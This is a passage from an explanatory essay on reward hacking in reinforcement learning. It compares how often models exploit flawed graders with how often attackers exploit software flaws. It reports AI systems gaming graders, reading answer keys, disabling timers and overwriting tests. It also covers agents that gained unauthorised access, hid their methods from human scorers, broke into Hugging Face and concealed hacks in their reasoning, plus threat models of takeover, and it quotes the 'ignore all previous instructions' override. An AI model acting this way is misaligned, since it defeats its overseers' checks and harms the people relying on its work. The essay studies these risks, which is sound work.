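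RL seems to push models towards reward-seeking even when nobody intends it. The same team taught OpenAI's model o3 that its grader's criteria differed from what its users or developers wanted. Rogero reports that o3 favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training progressed.

### Released models in 2025

Outside researchers usually can't see a leading company's training runs, but they can give its released models flawed tasks and measure the share of attempts in which the models cheat.

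METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) made an early version of o3 the best-known example of reward hacking. METR had tried to make its tasks resistant to cheating. On HCAST, a large set of tasks, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, this was more than 43 times as common, so it happened in at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, the model hacked in every run.

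One RE-Bench task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics processor. The grader had already calculated the correct answer to compare with the program's, so o3 searched the memory of the running programs, found that answer and returned it. o3 also disabled the function the grader used to time the program.

METR gives several possible reasons for the huge difference between the two sets. In RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function, which made flaws easier to spot and may have drawn its attention to them. RE-Bench's tasks may also have been harder, and the two sets used different software to run the model.

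Asking o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR tried five versions of the prompt for one task, with 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, 95% isn't clearly different from 80%. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether one of its hacks matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

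The 0.7% may well be too low. METR compared its two detection methods on an older Claude model, and together they found five hacks. Reading the highest-scoring runs found three, and a monitoring model found four. Each method missed at least one hack that the other caught, and there may be more that both missed.

### An RL-trained model and its sibling

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. Every task could be done honestly, but a model could also cheat by reading the grader's files, inventing results or skipping a required check. In one case, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but it opened a folder of grading data and copied the answers instead. This took two steps, while honest work takes about eight.

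The Chinese company DeepSeek built two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same base model. After basic training, V3 learned mostly from worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to RL. V3 exploited a flaw in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, about 23 times as often.

This is good evidence that something in R1-Zero's training made it hack more than V3, but it doesn't show that RL was the cause. V3 was trained on worked examples that R1-Zero never had, and these may have taught V3 to follow instructions properly. Thaman acknowledges that all of the two models' later training differed, not just the RL.

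The exact figures also deserve some caution. Each model did ten versions of each type of task, with six separately scored steps per version. One exploit in those 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, yet Thaman reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 on every type. The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is still much too large to come from rounding.

All 13 models exploited flaws more often when the tasks were harder to solve honestly. Thaman made a second version of each task with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but kept the same shortcuts. The typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. R1-Zero's rate of exploiting flaws rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%, though an increase that small could be chance.

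Changing the environment had a bigger effect. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked each step more strictly, the average hacking rate across all the models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. So even a single model's per-attempt rate depends heavily on the flaws it encounters.

### The latest models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes some results from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

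| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), "cheating" includes fooling a grader, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, a model had to free up disk space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

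The averages also give some idea of the per-target rate. No scenario can contribute more than 100%, so an average of 62.8% means Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at least once in 16 or more of the 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario, since Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

A model's cheating rate depends on the test, so it means little unless the test is named. On CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's scenarios. That was still the lowest rate of any model on CheatBench. Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, and Grok cheated 78% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Despite the different rates, Grok did badly and Claude fairly well on both tests.

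### What developers can change

In Gray Swan's test, every model faced the same scenarios with the same flaws, but the highest hacking rate was almost 80 times the lowest. Since every model had the same opportunities to cheat, the difference must come from the models themselves, and developers decide how to train them.

Ability doesn't fully explain the differences in hacking rates, though it may explain part of them, since a model that can't do a task honestly may be more likely to cheat. On Thaman's standard tasks, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar success rates (87.9% and 88.5%), but o3 exploited flaws in 11.8% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in none.

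Hacking rates can also vary a lot between models from the same company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. On Thaman's standard tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited flaws in 3.9% of attempts and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. On the harder versions, the rates were 8.2% and 1.8%. Google and Anthropic have both used RL throughout, so RL evidently doesn't always lead to a high rate of hacking.

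Comparing finished models can't show which training choices caused the differences in their hacking rates. Repairing flawed environments could be one cause, and penalising the hacks that a monitor catches could be another. Anthropic thinks updated environments for RL and alignment training explain an improvement in its models' behaviour, and says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

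Penalties could also make the measured hacking rate lower than the real one. METR warns that punishing detected hacks may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect, and that evaluators would need to look harder if obvious hacking disappeared. This could explain some of the low rates in Gray Swan's table, though nothing in the results indicates that it does.

### Why these are not rates of discovery

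Gray Swan's 62.8% and 0.8% are rates per attempt, in scenarios chosen to give the model an opportunity to cheat, so they aren't directly comparable with the roughly 1% for software vulnerabilities, which is a rate per flaw.

The models also weren't learning during these tests. METR points out that a model gets no reward for its score on an outside evaluation, so a hack there is evidence of habits it formed earlier, probably in training environments with similar flaws. A released model's high hacking rate could result from training that rewarded one kind of hack thousands of times or hundreds of kinds a few times each, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

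A low rate also doesn't show that the policy found few flaws during training. A developer might have caught the policy exploiting dozens of environments, repaired them all, gone back to an earlier copy of the model and released one that almost never cheats. Xiaomi's developers tried to do something like this by combining repairs with a correction to the reward. In such a case, a per-flaw rate for the training run would count the flaws as exploited, but the finished model would show hardly any trace of them.

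A hacking rate that looks low for a finished model can also be high enough to matter in training. If a policy tried a hack in 0.8% of its attempts, a training step with 256 responses would contain about two hacks. If the grader accepted every one, the exposure would be slightly above 1.92, the lowest at which an exploit took over in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Their cut-off doesn't hold for every model, and Gray Swan's 0.8% covers many kinds of cheating, which training would have to reinforce separately. But a developer who put even the best model in the table back into RL with a badly flawed grader couldn't count on its hacking rate staying at 0.8%.

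## What the cases share and where they differ

The exploitation rates in these studies range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the denominators the researchers used, so the table also gives the kind of rate.

| Case | Source | Counted | Out of | Rate | Kind of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, confirmed attacks | Root Evidence | 3,769 flaws | 253,912 catalogued flaws | 1.5% | Per flaw |
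| Software, any recorded attempt | Jacobs and colleagues | 12,243 flaws | 192,035 catalogued flaws | 6.4% | Per flaw |
| AI judges, 14 planted exploits | Lyu and colleagues | 14 exploited pairs | 462 pairs of a pattern and a run | 3% | Per flaw |
| The same runs | Lyu and colleagues | 12 runs | 33 runs | 36% | Per target |
| The same, hard problems only | Lyu and colleagues | 12 runs | 21 runs | 57% | Per target |
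| Biased rubric judge | Wang and colleagues | 6 settings | 8 settings | 75% | Per flaw and per target |
| Flawed rewards in simulators | Pan and colleagues | 5 rewards | 9 rewards | 56% | Per flaw and per target |
| Tests the model can overwrite, harder problems | Wu and Tang | 10 runs | 10 runs | 100% | Per flaw and per target |
| Number puzzle with an editable test | Khalifa and colleagues | 2 models | 8 models | 25% | Per target |
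| Hacks described in training documents | Golechha and colleagues | 4 runs | 8 runs | 50% | Per target |
| Published fixes fetched from GitHub | Zarov and colleagues | 24 sessions | 66 sessions | 36% | Per attempt |
| Leaked code in CodeWorld | Zhang and colleagues | Attempts that used it | All attempts in one early run | 12% | Per attempt |
| Released models | Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | All runs in 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% | Per attempt, after training |
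| Accepted bug fixes | Rajan | About 60 wrong fixes | 873 accepted fixes | 6.9% | Per attempt, passes only |
| SWE-bench tasks | Rajan | 11 hackable tasks | 49 tasks | 22% | None of the three |
| Terminal tasks | Zhong and colleagues | 323 hackable tasks | 1,968 tasks | 16% | None of the three |

### Which comparisons are fair

The experiment with AI judges is the closest match to the software data, because in both, researchers started with a list of known flaws and counted how many were exploited. The 3% that Lyu and colleagues found lies between the two software figures, so reinforcement learning exploited known flaws about as often as attackers do. The comparison is loose, however, because fine-tuning had already taught the policy all 14 exploits, which raised the rate, and some judges rejected nearly all of them, which lowered it.

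Counting the same 33 runs per target gives 36%, exactly 12 times as much. We'd need a good per-target rate for software to judge whether that is high, and there isn't one. VulnCheck reports only that a large majority of companies that make network edge devices keep having newly exploited flaws.

The XWEB EVO, the supermarket refrigeration controller, allows a rough comparison with the judge experiment. It has 14 published flaws, and attackers have exploited two. Each run in the experiment had 14 planted patterns, and in the 12 runs with any exploitation, the policy exploited one or two. The controller made the news because of the attacks, so it's fairer to compare it with those 12 runs than with all 33. In both cases, the target failed even though most of its flaws went unused.

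Studies in which researchers deliberately left one or a few flaws open report much higher rates, from 25% to 100%. The researchers chose flaws that a policy could plausibly learn to use, so software flaws with a module in Metasploit, the free attack toolkit, are a better comparison than the whole CVE catalogue. Attackers tried to exploit 60.5% of those flaws in one month, and the median of the five RL studies is 56%. The two figures are this close partly by luck, and the software figure includes failed attempts. Still, attackers seem to take up useful, easy exploits about as readily as policies do in training.

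The rows for SWE-bench and terminal tasks give the share of tasks with a known flaw. A policy might never use that flaw, so these shares aren't exploitation rates.

No study yet reports what share of the flaws in its training environments a policy exploited during a large production run. Zarov and colleagues come closest. They report 305 fixes across 114 repositories, but not how many of the repaired flaws the policy had exploited. MacDiarmid and colleagues used Anthropic's production environments, but only ones they knew to be vulnerable. To measure the rate, developers would have to list an environment's flaws before training, leave them unfixed, and record which ones the policy exploited. Few companies would want to do that with a model they planned to release.

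### Five conditions for exploitation

Five conditions explain most of the differences between the cases:

1. The search reaches the flaw.
2. Using the flaw pays better than honest work.
3. The search can try the same target many thousands of times.
4. Success makes the exploit more common and spreads it to other tasks.
5. The flaw stays open long enough.

Attackers can learn where a software flaw is from its CVE entry, whereas a policy has to produce the exploit itself. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, Lyu and colleagues found that training exploited none of the 112 patterns planted at the lowest dose, two of 112 at the middle dose and seven of 112 at the highest. This trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a separate run with nothing planted, the judge was easy to fool, but the policy produced only five matching answers in 76,800 and none of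 the exploits spread.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this kind of growth with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For an exploit, the equation gives a simple result. Suppose the exploit appears in a share *p* of outputs, and one update makes it *k* times as likely relative to everything else. Its share then rises by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*k* − 1) / (1 − *p* + *pk*)

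If *k* is 1.5, an exploit that starts at 20% gains about 7 percentage points in one update, while one that starts at 0.01% gains 0.005 points. An exploit that starts at zero gains nothing, however large the reward.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a similar account in its behavioral selection model. In this model, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, but how likely the pattern was beforehand also matters. A more capable policy can therefore exploit flaws that a weaker one never tries to exploit. When Zeng and colleagues told models to cheat, for example, Claude Opus 5 hacked more than twice as many terminal tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

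An attacker or a policy that reaches a flaw may not exploit it if an alternative works just as well. Attackers mostly compare a flaw with other flaws, and they have little reason to use new exploits while old ones still work. For a policy, the main alternative is doing the task. On easy problems in the judge experiment, some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4, almost five times the lowest level at which any exploit took over on hard problems, yet none of them spread. The exploits worked equally well on easy and hard problems, with judges accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns' answers on both. The difference was that honest answers received more reward on easy problems.

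Lyu and colleagues also accounted for this competition by scoring each pattern on how its acceptance rate compared with that of the policy's average answer. This score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure alone. This condition works differently when a flaw adds a bonus to honest work, as the word "silver" did in Prime Intellect's runs, because a policy can gain from the flaw even on tasks it already does well.

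### Attempts, copies and time

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls a task "grindable" if developers can run many attempts at it in parallel on identical copies. A thousand agents can work on the same coding problem, each with its own copy of the project. They can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Attackers who probe a live website could also be detected and blocked. Attackers can test downloadable software on their own machines as often as they like, but they still have to decide that it's worth their time.

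Within a single RL run, a flaw in shared grading code is open to far more attempts than a mistake in one problem's tests. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected contain more than 19.3 million rollouts, or about 59,000 per run. The policy could overwrite the tests on every problem, so that loophole was available in all 59,000 attempts. A mistake in one problem's tests would have been available in about 60, assuming the attempts were spread evenly over the 992 problems in their main set.

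Attackers reuse exploits that work, and training reinforces them, but training can also change behavior beyond the exploit itself. A Metasploit module lets thousands of people reuse an attack, but only against software with that particular flaw. An RL update changes the policy used for every other task. This matters more when the exploit is useful elsewhere. Overwriting a test function works on any problem with the same loophole, whereas the wrong programs that passed MBPP's weak tests had little in common.

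Software flaws often stay open longer than flaws in RL training. Companies typically take weeks to patch, and attackers still use flaws that are more than ten years old, while Zarov and colleagues audited their rollouts every few days. But the number of attempts before a repair matters more than the number of days. Each audit round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments, an average of roughly 70 to 700 per environment. In that many sessions, a hack that the policy tries once in 100 attempts has a 50% to 99.9% chance of appearing, while one that it tries once in 10,000 has less than a 7% chance. Frequent repairs can therefore stop a rare hack before training ever rewards it, provided someone finds the flaw without having seen the policy exploit it.

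Developers often don't notice hacks, or can't fix them fast enough. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them. AI reviewers may not help much with subtler cases. Rajan cites a study in which a model acting as judge identified malicious patches to SWE-bench projects with only 55.4% accuracy.

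### How much a fixed target raises the chance

Optimising a policy against a fixed target makes it far more likely to exploit a flaw that it can reach and that yields more reward than doing the task as intended. For other flaws, the optimisation makes little difference.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same policy before and after training. When Qwen3 4B could overwrite the tests on LeetCode problems, it hacked 0.09% of its answers before training and about 79% afterwards, nearly 900 times as many. In Zhang's MBPP runs, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong stayed at about 15%. Both graders accepted wrong code throughout training, but only the LeetCode grader had a flaw that could be exploited every time and earned much more reward than trying to solve the problem.

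The judge experiment shows the same split between flaws. On hard problems, training exploited 58% of the pairs with an exposure of at least 1.92 and none of the 270 pairs below that level. Twelve of the 13 hard-problem runs with at least one pattern at that level or higher ended in exploitation, and none of the other eight did.

Zero out of 270 pairs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, even if the pairs were independent. So the low-exposure flaws may be about as likely to be exploited as an ordinary software vulnerability.

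The overall rate is low despite such strong pressure because only 24 of the 294 pairs on hard problems, or 8.2%, had enough exposure. Multiplying 8.2% by 58% gives the overall per-flaw rate of 4.8%. For a production run, nobody knows what share of the flaws is both reachable and worth using. If it were 1%, the per-flaw rate would be only 1% even if the model exploited every one of them. If it were half, the rate could be far higher than any in the software data.

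### One habit, many flaws

The formula for independent flaws, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, can be badly wrong for RL. Learning one exploit of a grader makes the policy less likely to learn others, as happened with the planted patterns. Learning an exploit in one task can make exploits in other tasks more likely, because the same policy attempts all the tasks.

The simulator that Deng and colleagues built has a separate term for this help. In simplified form, its update is

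*S*<sub>next</sub> ∝ *αS* + *β*

Here *S* holds the policy's chances of answering each problem correctly, hacking it or doing something else. The factor *α* strengthens or weakens the policy's existing tendencies on a problem. The term *β* adds the effect of rewards on other problems, so hacking can begin on a problem where the policy has never hacked.

The problem whose hack spread most strongly to the others was to count the ways to colour a grid. The policy's program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Like the special-cased Roman numeral function, it solved almost nothing. The policy presumably carries over the habit of storing answers, since the stored numbers are useless on any other problem.

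As an invented example, suppose a training run has 100 flaws, each with a 1% chance of being exploited. If the flaws are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one exploit and almost no chance of ten or more. Now suppose that one run in 100 teaches the policy a habit that leads it to exploit all 100 flaws, and the other 99 runs produce no exploits. The average rate per flaw is still 1%, but the chance of any exploit falls to 1%. In this second case, a calculation that assumed independence would overestimate how often runs have exploits and greatly underestimate how many occur in an affected run.

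Real models fall somewhere in between. After EleutherAI fine-tuned both models, GPT-OSS 20B generalized hacking to unfamiliar exploits far more readily than Qwen 3 32B. They learned from examples rather than rewards, but the gap suggests that the dependence between flaws varies greatly from model to model.

The mix of training tasks may also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

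Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose developers can run 100,000 attempts, split evenly among the environments, and the policy tries each of two tricks about once in every 1,000 attempts. One trick works in a single environment, and the other, perhaps looking for the grader's files, works in all of them. With ten environments, the narrow trick succeeds about ten times and the general one about 100 times. With 1,000 environments, the general trick still succeeds about 100 times, but the narrow one will probably never succeed because its environment gets only 100 attempts.

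*Physics of RL* comes to a similar conclusion from a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. In this model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability means the variety must be multiplied by a roughly constant factor for it to still dominate.

In EleutherAI's RL experiment, Qwen 3 barely learned to use the 26 exploits. This fits the prediction about narrow tricks, since each exploit was useless on most problems. It also suggests that variety won't quickly produce a general hacking habit in a model with little tendency towards one. Variety should help honest general strategies too, such as reading instructions carefully and checking work, so more environments needn't mean more hacking.

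A general habit of cheating can also have limits. Anthropic's Hacker Opus extended its cheating only to other graded tasks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. In such a model, exploits in graded tasks would be strongly linked to one another but only weakly linked to behavior outside those tasks.

Good behavior can spread in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI supplemented its usual RL with a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas including honesty, reward hacking and health. Training on the health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking, although those conversations did not fix flaws in any coding task.

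## Whether the RL record carries over to flaws in an AI's alignment

Nearly all the exploitation rates from RL concern flaws in graders and environments, but the argument from software is about flaws in what a finished AI system pursues. For example, a model might be honest except when admitting a mistake would end a long project. Training may never reward that exception, and the situation that triggers it may be rare. The RL record is relevant to such a flaw only if flawed rewards caused it, or if something searches for ways to exploit it.

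### Why a stray flaw might go unused

Policies exploit a flaw in a grader because each use earns reward, but nothing obviously rewards a model for acting on a stray flaw in its own values. Quintin Pope (2023) makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI risk in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*.

Pope argues that a security method that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, but that a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time won't get worse in this way. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, doesn't change in response to the method.

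Pope also expects that developers could make a method that works 99% of the time nearly perfect, such as by training several models and having them check one another. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of bad values, two or more would be bad only 0.03% of the time. But models trained on the same flawed environments often fail together. All ten of Wu and Tang's runs on harder problems ended in hacking, so a vote among those models would not have helped.

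An AI's values also don't have to hold in every possible situation. Pope points out that anyone would behave badly under enough pain or hunger, but we don't conclude that everyone is immoral. The test is whether a person or an AI moves towards such situations or avoids them. The determined attempts to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, for example, came from users, not from ChatGPT itself.

Some RL results also support this side. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents played games in which a familiar key usually worked but they sometimes needed to switch to something else. RL mostly improved their choices, closing 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original model and the best possible policy on new problems. But when switching was rarely the right choice, RL strengthened the agents' habit of using the key, and they did worse than without RL. This suggests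 that training can miss a flaw that is rarely useful to exploit, just as it missed a skill that was rarely rewarded.

However, a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated a trait that had no effect on the reward, which depended only on the quality of an action. The trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. A model could pick up a habit of overstating its confidence in this way, if its confident answers were more often right. This differs from exploitation because the process doesn't search for situations where the habit would do damage.

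### Why RL may still be the right comparison

Pope's post argued that training has no intelligent adversary, and that the only attackers are users who try to trick the finished model. Commenters objected that this leaves out the AI itself. One wrote that the whole point of artificial intelligence is that the intelligence is inside the system. Pope answered that a misaligned AI would be an intelligent adversary but the laws governing training are not, and agreed that security thinking would be appropriate once such an AI existed.

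The commenter accepted that training is neutral, but described it as a search for a program that scores well on whatever the developers measure. The commenter thought that most things they could measure would lead to a misaligned AI, and that developers therefore need to think like security engineers before they have an opponent. The two sides disagree about what share of possible training set-ups produce good values, and neither had measured it.

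Pope expected less reward hacking from large models, because their early training on text teaches them what people usually mean by an instruction. Later evidence only partly supports this. Qwen3 4B almost never overwrote its tests at first, but usually did by the end of RL.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking to a weakness in how the internet directs traffic. Network operators tell one another which routes they offer, and data follows the route that looks best. A malicious operator can announce a false route and divert traffic, much as a policy can fake a test result and collect the reward. Security researchers want to use cryptography to make routes harder to forge, and Williams-King and colleagues think AI training also needs some way to verify results.

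Comparing a policy to a malicious operator assumes part of what the comparison is meant to show. The operator already has a goal that conflicts with everyone else's, but a policy may have no such goal when training starts. The comparison therefore fits an AI that is already misaligned better than it fits the training that might produce one.

The RL comparison is stronger if a capable AI can search for flaws by itself. Williams-King and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into a machine that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that ran the test machines and used it to start the missing machine. This happened during an evaluation, so no training update rewarded the discovery.

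A much larger search took place in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that the agents gained administrator access to an internal store of code in June. They had no way to send messages, so they created empty folders and wrote their messages in the folder names. About 1,200 agents joined in. Within a day they had worked out how the system generated the answer keys to their tasks, and then spent days building a way to hide this from human scorers.

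In July, agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of an answer key. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes similar attacks by models from Anthropic and Meta. Many of the models in these incidents had their usual cybersecurity guardrails turned off, so the incidents can't show how often released models would do this. They do show that models can search for flaws and exploit them without further training.

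Whether the RL record carries over to a flaw therefore depends on whether the flaw meets the five conditions for exploitation. A small gap in a model's honesty meets few of them if the model gains nothing by using it. A strong desire for high scores meets more, because it gives the model a reason to look for other flaws. For reward hacking to lead to a catastrophe, the flawed reward has to affect the model's goals, the search has to continue after training, developers have to miss the problem or fail to fix it, and the result has to be very harmful.

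### From a flawed reward to a flawed goal

The best evidence that RL can give a model a goal its developers didn't want comes from the o3 experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers took copies of o3 from an RL run without safety training and fine-tuned them on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. For the others, the two preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

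| Stage of RL | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, o3's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The test can't show whether o3 pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

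Copies of o3 from late in training changed their actions to suit a new belief about the reward. This fits poorly with Pope's view that optimising a network for an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Pope compares such a network to water, which settles at the lowest point it can reach but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower.

But other models have learned to hack without learning to pursue reward persistently. Yudelson and Ivanov found that in unfamiliar environments, their models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. In a maze task, the file that set the reward was easy to game. The models discovered this a few times, but they usually didn't look. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of tricks but only a slight drive to use them, though longer training might have strengthened that drive.

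In the simulations described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's Hacker Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or interest in reward beyond the current episode. A model like this could do serious damage during one task, but it would have little reason to make long-term plans.

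People also disagree about what the flaws in everyday use reveal. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist describes these flaws as habits left over from training, with no goal behind them. Astral Codex Ten's example is a clickbait writing style that a model keeps using after a user has repeatedly objected. Nostalgebraist suspects that habits like this carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate cheating stays in graded tasks. A critic replied that growing evidence from many models contradicts this.

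Developers can also weaken the link between rewards and goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirmed Anthropic's findings that a model that learns to hack in training can start to misbehave in other ways, and that permitting the hacking during training reduces this spread. Sound training environments also helped reduce it. Training the model on documents meant to prevent the spread didn't work, even though the model appeared to believe them when tested.

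### Search after training

Companies usually stop updating a model's weights once they release it, so a successful exploit no longer makes the next one more likely. In this respect, a released model is more like ordinary software than like a policy in training. But Pope notes that developers could let models learn continuously from use, and that OpenAI already trained ChatGPT against tricks its users had discovered.

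Users can keep searching for flaws even when the model doesn't change. Williams-King and colleagues report that for 22 months, people could get OpenAI's models to ignore their developers' instructions by asking them to "ignore all previous instructions". Trying this takes a few seconds, so it resembles software flaws that have a ready-made Metasploit module, which attackers exploit far more often than most others.

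The search could also spread between copies of a model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluations. One copy might develop a more ambitious goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task. It could then pass the goal to other copies, for example through shared memory, so the goal might need to arise in only one copy. The essay cites a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. That shows a strange trait spreading, but a plan to seize power would probably be much harder to pass on and carry out.

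### Noticing and repairing flaws in time

Developers have a good chance of noticing some kinds of misaligned AI. Redwood Research points out that an AI that pursues only a high score on its current task can't wait years for a better opportunity, so it will probably cheat while developers are still watching. People outside the company can also catch mistakes. Understanding AI describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project during a UK government safety test, and the project's owner noticed and rejected it.

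Other incidents took much longer to discover. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been involved in a security incident in January. Anthropic's earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts, and the company then widened the search to about 481 million. OpenAI's models had misbehaved on its servers for two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

A model's written reasoning can also hide a hack. Golechha and colleagues trained models using RL with a common penalty for drifting too far from their starting version. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning often described solving the problem honestly. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could easily have missed the hacks.

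Developers may be unable to train away a problem even when they notice it. An honest model and one that pursues only reward will give the same answers whenever the grader rewards honesty, so both earn the same reward and training does not favor either. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano shares METR's concern that penalties can teach models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Companies may also carry on after seeing warning signs because they are racing one another.

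### How much harm an exploit does

Most of the hacks in the RL studies did little harm beyond spoiling an experiment or a training run. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a hackable reward need not produce a harmful policy, let alone a catastrophic one. Llama put nobody in danger when it learned to put the word "silver" in every text, but the same kind of flaw would matter much more in an AI that ran a power station.

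A model that pursues high scores may also be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research suggests that developers could promise it those scores in return for cooperation. Copies of the model might also fail to work together, since each would pursue its own reward and could gain by reporting another copy.

The same essay describes ways a desire for high scores could end in disaster. If companies rely on AI to do safety research, a model that cares only about what reviewers can check may produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. This could lead people to trust a dangerous system, even if the model never wanted power or attacked anyone.

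A much more capable AI might decide that taking control is the surest way to get even a reward that is easy to provide. According to the essay, people probably could not keep a vastly superhuman AI of this kind under control. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that AIs will develop such motives, especially if developers use techniques that let well-behaved models score highly.

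### An illustrative chain of probabilities

Even if RL is almost certain to exploit a particular flaw, a catastrophe still requires the later steps, and their probabilities multiply. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each assumes that the previous steps have happened.

| Step | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| Training exploits the flaw | 99% | 99% |
| The flaw matters, because it gives the model a seriously harmful goal that it acts on after training | 20% | 90% |
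| Nobody notices in time | 30% | 90% |
| Nobody can undo the damage | 30% | 90% |
| All four | 1.8% | 72% |

With a 1% chance of exploitation, the totals would be 0.018% and 0.73%. If the software figure is the wrong one to use, correcting it could make the risk 99 times as high. Even then, the higher total would be about 72%, well short of near-certainty. To reach 95%, the other three probabilities would have to average about 98.6%, and evidence about how often policies exploit graders can't establish that.

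Chains like this can make a risk look too small, because it's easy to choose a moderate number for each step and forget that the steps are connected. An AI capable of doing great harm would probably also be good at hiding, so the chance that nobody notices should be higher once the earlier steps have happened. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a person deliberately misusing an AI.

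Some of the people most worried about AI don't claim that disaster is nearly certain. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and hopes the real chance is much lower. Christiano also says there are no past cases to calculate the number from. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Hindustan Times. These estimates are personal judgements about every route to disaster, so they can't confirm the numbers in the table.

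### Many flaws and repeated chances

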